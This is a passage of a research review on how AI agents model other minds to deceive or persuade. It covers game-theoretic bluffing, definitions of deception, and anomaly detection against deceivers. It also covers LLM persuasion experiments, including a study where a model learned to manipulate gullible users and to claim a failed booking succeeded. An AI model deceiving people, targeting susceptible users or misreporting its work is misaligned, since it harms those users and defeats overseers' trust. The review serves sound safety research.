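The second-order program was much harder to beat than the first-order one, but the third-order program won no more often than the second-order one, which fits the simulations. Students' choices also resembled deeper reasoning when the program reasoned more deeply, reaching the third or fourth order against the third-order program. These estimates may overstate how deeply students reasoned, because the numbers were arranged in a circle and a student could look for a pattern in the size of the opponent's jumps. A simple learner who thinks in terms of jumps can look like a first-order reasoner who thinks in terms of numbers.

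Larger groups show a similar pattern. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Theory of mind in the Mod game* compared groups of five simulated players with earlier data on people. People tended to move up by zero to four numbers each round, and second- and third-order agents reproduced this better than simpler ones. People could also let a computer choose at random for them, which would have kept others from outguessing them. They used this option for only 9% of their choices, apparently because they believed they could predict one another.

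### New betting games for language models

The Mod game gives players many rounds to learn about an opponent. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on single deals, with no memory of earlier ones. Its software generates two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. One game combines two betting rounds with paid peeks at the opponent's hand, hidden positions and a possible card swap. Twelve models played 50 of the generated games in 40,412 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above the average model, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below.

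To measure how much knowing an opponent's strategy helps, Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without a description of the strategy. The description improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips a game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30. In five games small enough to solve exactly, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played almost perfect best responses when they knew the strategy. Without it, they covered 81% and 71% of the distance from the worst response to the best. Llama covered 53% whether or not it knew the strategy.

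Reasoning about an opponent was less useful than being told its strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had another model score 9,778 samples of the players' written reasoning. More planning was associated with higher winnings in games that depend on later moves, as was more attention to private information in games where it matters most. More reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings, even in games where the opponent's strategy matters most. This result is correlational, but a plausible explanation is that a single deal offers little evidence of how an opponent plays.

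In zero-sum games, players can also protect themselves without modelling the opponent. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays each side equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent believes. The leading models broke even against equilibrium play in 27 solved games. Modelling the opponent can then help only by exploiting mistakes, and the strongest models made few. The merging game has several equilibria, so an equilibrium strategy does not give the same protection there.

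### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over a map of Europe and need allies to make progress, but promises are not binding and everyone reveals their moves at the same time. Shadarevian and colleagues list CICERO, which Meta built for Diplomacy and described in *Science* in 2022, among the systems specialised for a single game. CICERO predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, considering both how strong a move was and how likely a person was to make it. It used these predictions to choose its own moves, then wrote messages to fit its plans. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average.

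CICERO considered what a conversation implied for the current turn, but not how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between CICERO and people. CICERO consistently outplayed them, but more through strategy than communication, and it struggled to persuade or deceive. Even in a game known for its negotiations, it could win by predicting other players' moves and planning well, without much skill at changing what they believed.

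## How a deeper reasoner can deceive a shallower one

An agent that models other players' beliefs can plan to change those beliefs, either to inform the players or to mislead them. Whether a particular case counts as deception depends on the definition.

### Where influence becomes deception

Influence is any action that an agent chooses because of how it will change another agent's behaviour. Some influence is manipulation, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of that term in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether the system changes them as part of a plan, whether they are unaware of how it is trying to change them, and whether it harms them. They think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They call influence persuasion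 if the person knows about it and willingly goes along with it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not agree to it. Coercion typically leaves the person only one acceptable option. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

The car that nudges into a driver's lane is hard to classify as either coercion or persuasion. The driver can see the car, though she may not know that its planner chose the movement to make her yield. If the car is committed to merging, she gets 1 point by yielding and loses 20 by not yielding, so yielding is her only acceptable option, which looks like coercion. But the nudge also gives her accurate information about what the car will do, and she may accept it as a normal part of driving, which would make it persuasion.

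Deception has a more exact definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate one that Ward and colleagues published in 2023. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intent are defined here by how an agent behaves. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning it would be just as willing to use the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed either way.

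By this definition, the nudging car deceives the driver if it would back off when challenged. She yields because she falsely believes that it will merge whatever she does. The car's own plan does not treat that belief as true, and the car would have no need to nudge if she were certain to yield anyway. A car committed to merging could make the same movement without deceiving anyone. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know what the car would have done if she had held her speed.

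Suppose a car buyer negotiating with a seller cares most about the delivery date but doesn't mention it. If the seller has no idea what he cares about, his silence leaves her ignorant but gives her no false belief. If she has assumed that he cares most about price, and he stays silent because her mistake helps him, it is harder to say whether he is deceiving her. Philosophers disagree about omissions, according to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), and some count maintaining a false belief as deception. Under Ward's definition, the buyer's silence is also deception if he kept quiet to affect her offers. Starace and colleagues note that CICERO similarly filtered out messages that would have disclosed hostile plans, so an ally who read only the friendly ones could easily have come to expect no attack.

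Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't have to create a false belief. A recommender system might keep someone watching a long video series by exploiting her reluctance to abandon something she has spent hours on. Misleading someone with true statements is a borderline case of deception. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes. If you conclude that your flight is unusually dangerous, you have a false belief that the speaker doesn't share, so the speaker has deceived you. This kind of deception may be more common than lying. Starace and colleagues discuss a game character built to deceive that used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. Fact-checking its statements would have missed the misdirection.

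Starace and colleagues call a claim persuasion if the agent acts as though the claim is true, and deception if the agent doesn't. Suppose a sales chatbot tells each customer that a car is reliable and would say so even if it weren't. By this test the chatbot deceives every customer, but by Ward's definition it deceives only those whose car is unreliable, because the others end up with a true belief.

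Some definitions of deception do not require intent. *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers such broad definitions useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. For example, a language model might repeat a popular misconception only because it learned that those words usually come next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view, on which misleading someone by accident is not deception. The argument about depth of reasoning concerns this narrower kind of deception, in which an agent chooses an action because it misleads.

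### The argument from depth

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent that models how its actions change another agent's beliefs can choose actions for that effect.
2. If another agent's false belief pays better than a true one, maximising reward favours actions that create the false belief.
3. An agent cannot represent reasoning deeper than its own, so it cannot explain a deception planned at a greater depth.

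A deeper agent can therefore deceive a shallower one whenever it benefits from the other's false beliefs, and the shallower agent will not be able to work out how. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument using interactive POMDPs. It describes an earlier simulation in which buyers who reasoned more deeply feigned interest in an item they didn't want so that the seller would lower the price of the one they wanted.

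The first premise is structural, because it holds for any planner with such a model, whatever the payoffs. Alon and colleagues break the effect of agent i's action on agent j's next action into three factors:

effect on j's action = (effect of i's action on j's belief) × (effect of j's belief on j's plan) × (effect of j's plan on j's action)

If any factor is zero, i cannot influence j in this way. The first factor is zero for a driver who doesn't look at the robot, and the second is zero for a driver who will hold her speed whatever she believes. So i can deceive j only if j draws conclusions from i's behavior and acts on them.

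An agent can benefit from giving another agent false beliefs in some games, but not in fully cooperative ones like Hanabi. Even where deception would help, an agent that learns by trial and error may never discover it.

Interactive POMDPs and other models with a fixed depth of reasoning have a built-in limit on what a shallower agent can represent. People don't necessarily have this limit, because they can change how deeply they reason. A victim may also notice that something is wrong without being able to explain it.

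Depth also isn't necessary for deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives an example with an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees this, but not the army's strength, decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending, instead of 1 by retreating.

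Under Ward's definition, the weak army deceives the enemy, which acts as though the army were strong. The enemy may know the army's full policy, including the bluff, but it holds back because nine out of ten defending armies are strong. A victim that reasons less deeply than its opponent is worse off, because it can't calculate how often the opponent is bluffing.

Agents can also behave in ways that look deceptive without reasoning about anyone's mind. De Weerd and colleagues cite simulations in which associative learning produced such behaviour. An agent can learn which actions get the response it wants without knowing that they work by creating false beliefs.

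### Feigning randomness

Alon and colleagues demonstrate the argument in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They divide the money that way if the receiver accepts, but both get nothing if she rejects.

The receiver is at DoM(0) on the depth-of-mentalising scale that Wagner and colleagues also use. She considers three types of sender, none of which models her:

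- A random sender makes every offer with equal probability.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.1 values only what it keeps above 0.1.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.5 values only what it keeps above 0.5.

Threshold senders start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver rejects. Her best plan against them is to keep rejecting until they won't go any higher or she has too few rounds left to benefit. A random sender doesn't respond to rejection, so she should accept whatever it offers.

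The deceiver is a DoM(1) sender with one of the two thresholds, and it can simulate how the receiver's beliefs will change. If the receiver recognised it as a threshold sender, she would use rejection to push its offers up, so it pretends to be random.

First, it makes a fairly generous offer, say 0.5. A random sender makes this offer one time in 11, or 9.1%, while a threshold sender that follows the quantal response formula with a precision of 10 makes it only 0.4% of the time. If the receiver initially thought the three types were equally likely, she now puts the probability that the sender is random at about 0.91.

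Then the sender cuts its offers sharply. She doesn't become suspicious, though she should. The low offers don't count against the random type, which is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. They also don't fit a threshold sender, which would keep repeating an offer once she had accepted it. She still believes that rejection is useless, so she accepts.

The sender gives up some reward with the first offer but more than recovers it later. On average, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. A random sender's offers average 0.5, so these senders kept roughly 0.70 and 0.85 of each unit. All three of Ward's conditions hold. The receiver acts on the false belief that the sender is random, the sender does not share that belief, and the sender would not have made the generous first offer if the receiver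 had been certain to accept low ones.

In this simulation, the deceiver knows which types the receiver considers, how she updates her beliefs and how precisely she chooses. A system that had to guess these things about a person might make too low a first offer or reduce its offers too soon.

### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver can't represent a DoM(1) sender, but she can check whether any type she does represent would behave like this. Alon and colleagues add such a check to the interactive POMDP and call the result the aleph-IPOMDP. The check uses two summaries of what has happened so far, because the probability of the exact sequence doesn't help when a random sender makes all sequences equally likely.

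One summary is how repetitive the offers are. For each type, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 - δ percentiles of the simulated ones. The other summary is the receiver's total reward, which must lie between the ω and 1 - ω percentiles of the totals she would expect from that type. For each type θ, she records

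f_t(θ) = f_(t-1)(θ) × Z_1(θ) × Z_2(θ)

Z_1 is 1 if the sequence of offers passes and 0 if it fails, and Z_2 is defined the same way for the total reward. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails once. If every type fails, she concludes that she is facing someone outside her model and rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

This costs her money too, but its main purpose is deterrence. The DoM(1) sender can predict when the alarm will go off, so it has to imitate a random sender more closely. In the simulations, it varied its offers and kept the receiver's total within the permitted range. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

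A lower ratio doesn't always leave the receiver with more money. Under some settings she earned less than half as much as she did without the defence, because the sender eventually set off the alarm and effectively ended the game. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 engaged only when the tests were lenient, since stricter ones would have required offers it did not consider worthwhile. No single setting was best against both deceivers and a truly random sender.

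False alarms do the most harm with the random sender, because it has done nothing wrong and will not change its behaviour. If the receiver accepts everything, 12 random offers give her 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With ω at 0.3, her total must be between about 5.4 and 6.6 to pass, and roughly 60% of random senders would fail on the final total alone. With ω at 0.1, the range is 4.6 to 7.4, and about 20% would fail. The actual rates would be higher, because she repeats the test every round and never reinstates a type. She may also stop cooperating with a sender who has been unusually generous, since a total above the range fails too.

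An innocent sender can also set off the receiver's alarm because the receiver's model of ordinary senders is slightly wrong or because someone made a mistake. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could explain some paranoid beliefs in people. Wagner and colleagues describe needless suspicion as a risk of reasoning too deeply in a cooperative task, but here a shallow reasoner becomes suspicious without any theory of the other player's motives. Rejecting one offer as a warning, or some other response milder than permanent refusal, would make false alarms less harmful but would probably also be a weaker deterrent.

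A player gives up less to protect itself from deception in a zero-sum game, as Alon and colleagues' second example shows. A row player and a column player repeatedly play one of two games, and in the cases below only the row player knows which one. They see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative of each.

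| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | -2 |
| **Game 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | -2 |
| **Game 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who treats the column player as random prefers the bottom row in game 2 but the top row in game 1, where the top row averages 2 points and the bottom row 0.67. A DoM(0) column player who sees the top row therefore infers game 1, plays middle and loses nothing. A DoM(1) row player exploits this by opening with the bottom row in game 1. The column player wrongly infers game 2, plays left and loses 4 points. The average gap between the two players' payoffs was 7 points, out of a possible 8 in a single round.

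A DoM(2) column player recognises the trick and plays right, so the row player loses 2 points whenever it chooses the bottom row. The row player, now the shallower reasoner, mistakes these moves for random errors. With the aleph check, it notices that no DoM(0) player would choose this way so often and switches to the row with the better worst case. In game 1 this is the top row, which an honest player would also choose. The column player responds with middle, and both get zero. The row player protects itself without giving up any mutual gains, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game has to reject money to do so.

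### Misleading offers and hidden roles

In Colored Trails, the chip-trading game from the section on negotiation, a ToM2 agent reveals or disguises its goal, depending on which it expects will earn it more. To mislead its partner, it can exaggerate the value of the chips it has and understate the value of the ones it needs.

Second-order reasoning helped these agents against ToM1 partners but not against ToM0 partners. This fits the idea that deception requires a partner who draws conclusions from the deceiver's actions. A ToM0 agent doesn't reason about its partner's goal, so it can't form a false belief about that goal. The higher scores against ToM1 partners don't prove deception, however, because revealing a goal can also lead to a better deal.

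These agents can plan a deception from the start because their designers gave them the necessary model. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) studied whether agents could learn to deceive through training. In their game, four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and kill him, and one green player cuts wood. The blue players have to work together but can't see who is on their team.

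Some red players received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about their role. For each action, the red agent estimated

ρ = (probability that a red player would do this) / (probability that the observer would expect from someone whose role is uncertain)

and received a bonus proportional to -log ρ. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If red players take an action 10% of the time, and the observer would expect it 40% of the time overall, then ρ is 0.25. Seeing the action lowers the observer's belief that the player is red to 5%, so it earns a positive bonus. Estimating ρ takes a second-order belief, since the agent has to predict what the observer expects of it.

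| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |
| Red's average score, from -10 to 10 | -8.71 | -7.21 |

A blue player who only counted how many players were in each role would have averaged 0.659, so blue players seem to have done worse by watching the deceptive red players than they would have by ignoring the game. But the 95% intervals, about ±0.07 to 0.08, overlap and both include 0.659. The improvement in red's score is statistically clearer but small, and it appeared only at the end of training.

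Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, although winning the game was already worth points. Deception may have been less useful than it looks, or too hard to discover. Green learned to hide its role without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had started to imitate green, and that green therefore had to stop looking green to keep blue from shooting it. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a current language model has been trained on many descriptions of bluffing, so red's failure is weak evidence of what such a model would do.

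### When informing pays and when misleading pays

The depth of reasoning that lets an agent deceive others also lets it inform them, as in legible motion and Hanabi hints. Alon and colleagues note that in cooperative games, influencing a partner's beliefs usually means revealing something the partner doesn't know.

Sahbane and colleagues have a second example, in which the sender gains by informing the listener in some cases and misleading it in others. The sender sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and reports one to the listener, who bets on what the number is. In 90% of cases, the sender gains when the bet is correct. In the other 10%, it gains more if the listener bets one number too high, with 2 wrapping round to 0. The sender does best by telling the truth in the 90% and lying in the 10%. The listener should still follow the report, since that wins 90% of the bets and guessing would win a third.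 If the sender wanted to lie in more than half of the cases, a listener who knew this would do better to bet one number below the report, and the lie would stop working.

A sender benefits from informing another agent truthfully when that agent's best response to the truth also helps the sender. Misleading the agent is worthwhile if the sender gains from an action the agent would take only by mistake, the agent still has reason to respond to the signal, and the gain exceeds the likely loss from being discovered. Both situations can occur at different points in the same game.

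Deception can keep working after it is discovered. Suppose some robots that nudge into a driver's lane are committed to merging, and the rest are bluffing and will back off if she holds her position. Yielding gives her 1 point either way. Holding gives her 3 points against a bluffing robot but loses her 20 against a committed one, because they crash. If m is the share of committed robots, holding gives her 3 - 23m points on average, so she should yield whenever m is above about 0.087. This threshold is low because a crash is so much worse for her than yielding. A fleet could therefore bluff nine times out of ten, and drivers who knew this would still do best to yield.

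Preventing an agent from influencing others would stop it from deceiving them, but it would also stop it from informing them. Sahbane and colleagues tried this by training the sender as though its actions had no effect on the other player's choice. The army learned to be honest because it still earned a point for the action that suited its strength. The sender in the betting game learned nothing because it could earn points only by influencing the listener. A second method, called shielding, accepted a new policy only if a program found no deception in any possible situation. The sender then learned to report the true number every time. The program could check every situation because the games were tiny. It also had to work out what the listener believed, because it used Ward's definition.

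## Whether persuading people depends on modelling their minds

Experiments with language models give little support to the prediction that an AI will persuade people poorly if it struggles to work out what they think, or that it will persuade a person much better if it knows more about her. Both predictions would follow if an AI's influence over people came from theory of mind, as the argument that deeper reasoners can deceive shallower ones suggests.

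### Persuading a program and persuading people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. The target chooses among three policy proposals, each with an effect on three things the target may care about. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target is missing four.

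In one example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target switches to A if it learns that A speeds up AI development, which it likes, and that C makes AI less safe, which it dislikes. But if the persuader also reveals the benefits of B, the target chooses B. Saying nothing fails, and so does saying everything. A persuader who picks facts at random wins only if both of the facts it needs come up and neither of two harmful ones does. After n random picks, the chance of this is

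P = (7/9)^n × [1 - 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

which peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

Moore and colleagues tested people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, as persuaders. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others the persuader had to find out. The target was either a program, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person choosing by their own values. The program answered questions truthfully, offered no other information, and switched only when new facts made another proposal better by its assigned values. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

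| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |

o3 was much better than people at choosing which facts to reveal when it could see what the program knew and valued, but it did no better than chance when it had to find this out. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 a game against 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Revealing five facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

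With human targets, o3 succeeded in about half of the hidden games while asking an average of less than one question per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion does not require "planning theory of mind", their term for using a causal understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change it. They suggest that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them.

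Moore and colleagues tested whether o3 had succeeded only because people volunteered more about themselves, which would have helped it find the right facts. They calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. The conversations in which o3 persuaded 51% of the role-players would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Some of this gap is harmless, because the program keeps its first choice when two proposals look equally good, whereas a person may go along with the persuader. The role-players chose differently from the program in 39% of games. About half of those choices were just as good for them by their assigned values and the rest were better, so o3 was not talking them into bad choices. When people used their own values, a persuader could also change what they wanted, as well as what they knew.

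The results with people are less secure than they look in the table. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values, and so had the least need to infer them. Its 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also excluded half of the completed role-play games, and 61% of the completed games played with people's own values, because the target's first choice did not fit the recorded values. o3's failure against the program may be due to weak planning over several steps, or to the program's unnatural reticence, rather than to a poor ability to model minds.

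This evidence also comes from one task and one model, which newer models have since replaced. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, GPT-5 produced the required beliefs in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform people. But it controlled everything the characters saw, so the test resembles the games in which o3 could see the target's mental states. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 could draw out a stranger's values in conversation and then use them. Newer models weaken the claim that language models can't plan in this way. They weaken the claim that persuasion doesn't require such planning much less, because o3 persuaded people without showing any sign of being able to do it.

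### How much it helps to know the person

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether information about a person helps a model persuade them. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained on such information along with demographic details, or chose their replies using a second model trained that way. The table compares the average gain in persuasion from using this information with the gains from other changes, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

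| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies that a second model predicts will change beliefs most (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of similar size | 3.5 |

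Prompts to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on listening and exchanging experiences, so these strategies should gain the most from understanding the listener.

The 0.4 points measure what information about a person adds to a conversation in which she is already explaining herself, so they don't include the value of responding to what she says. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to people's replies, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

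*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed components one at a time from conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory the person believed. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the drop was 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single written message kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. That message still answered the reasons the person had given, as did every version that used evidence, so the study never removed tailoring. An AI may well need a first-order belief about what someone believes and why, but nothing in these results suggests that it needs to know what that person believes about the AI.

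The volume of information also seems to explain why AI now out-persuades skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. Even after coaching, the debaters shifted opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did. When the researchers held the AI to human message length and writing speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead disappeared. For 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

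There is some evidence on the other side. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so using an inaccurate model of someone can be less effective than using none.

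A chatbot that knows its users well may also get few chances to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant, and many of them supplied it with their preferences from another AI. After four weeks, some of the assistants began arguing against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The subject never came up for 40% of the people in the covert group. Even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

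### Learning whom to manipulate

An AI can learn to exploit certain people without anyone giving it a theory of how their minds work. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to earn approval from simulated users. In therapy conversations, some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

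The model only had to link a cue in the description to a reply that earned approval. This is a crude first-order model of the user, far simpler than the nested beliefs of an interactive POMDP. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the manipulation. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The study used simulated users and an old model, so it shows how targeting can arise but not how common it is today.

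### What this means for risk

Limiting what an AI knows about its user would leave most of its persuasive power intact. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information contributed only 0.4 points of the average effect of 9.4 points. Such a limit might do more to protect susceptible users from being targeted, but only if the signs of their susceptibility were in stored data, and a lonely or credulous person may reveal those signs in the first message.

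A poor score on a theory-of-mind test doesn't show that a system is safe either. Judged only by its games against the program, o3 would have seemed unable to plan how to persuade a target whose mental state was hidden, yet it persuaded people about half the time. A high score still matters for deceptions that depend on predicting the victim's beliefs, as when the sender in the ultimatum game pretends to act randomly.

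People don't always learn from experience with an AI. Drivers in the simulator found ways round a pushy robot car, but they could see what it did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, which people don't get on most subjects they discuss with an AI, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

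### Objectives that do not reward changing beliefs

One proposed limit would stop developers from rewarding a model for changing what its users believe. This limit would cover the second model in the table above, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. Using that model to choose replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading model of the time. Choosing replies this way also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points across the open models.

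A narrow version of the rule would not cover the training that Williams and colleagues studied, where the reward was user approval and was defined without reference to beliefs. In one of their tasks, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users who believed this gave their approval. To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply to every reward that a false belief can increase, including most measures of satisfaction, sales and time spent.

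Even a broad rule on training would not stop operators from asking a finished model to persuade, or prevent persuasion that nobody asked for. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI told to inform rather than persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. This is an argument against forbidding AIs to change beliefs at all, since a tutor or a doctor's assistant ought to correct false ones. Training an AI to ignore its influence altogether would also stop it from informing people, as happened with the sender in the betting game.

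### Disclosure

The EU AI Act's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 with an AI label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

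Disclosing only the aim may have less effect. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. The difference from the usual 10.9 was not statistically detectable, though a sample of that size could have missed a moderate difference. In the British study, the instruction to conceal may have put people on their guard, but the design can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the notice.

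Disclosure would reveal the hidden purpose a campaign or company gives a chatbot only if they report it honestly. It would miss manipulation that a model learned from user approval, because there would be no instruction to disclose. A notice about purpose also doesn't show whether the claims are true, so it may weaken an honest public health campaign as much as a dishonest one.

### Testing whether beliefs become more accurate

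A more direct test is to ask people questions with known answers before and after they talk to the AI. This can show whether the AI informed or misled them, which a measure of persuasion can't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Users' own ratings would have been a poor guide, because they rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the theory.

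Checking each claim would catch only part of the problem. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, and an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut this to 4.6. Much of the remaining effect seems to have come from facts chosen and arranged to mislead, but a test of beliefs would still detect the harm. The test can also reveal differences between models. When instructed to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and lowered belief by 14.0.

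The test would miss persuasion on questions with no known answer, such as whether a country should adopt a basic income, and changes in what people value or do. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, and nobody had to acquire a false belief. In the same project, the effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and a gain in accuracy measured straight after a conversation may fade in the same way. Such a gain may also leave people no better at judging the next claim for themselves, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found.

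Averages can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. Suppose an AI makes 98% of its users 10 points more accurate and the other 2% 40 points less accurate. Average accuracy still rises by 9 points, so the system passes a test based on the average. To catch this, testers would have to deliberately recruit the people most likely to be susceptible and report their results separately, since a random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 who became less accurate.
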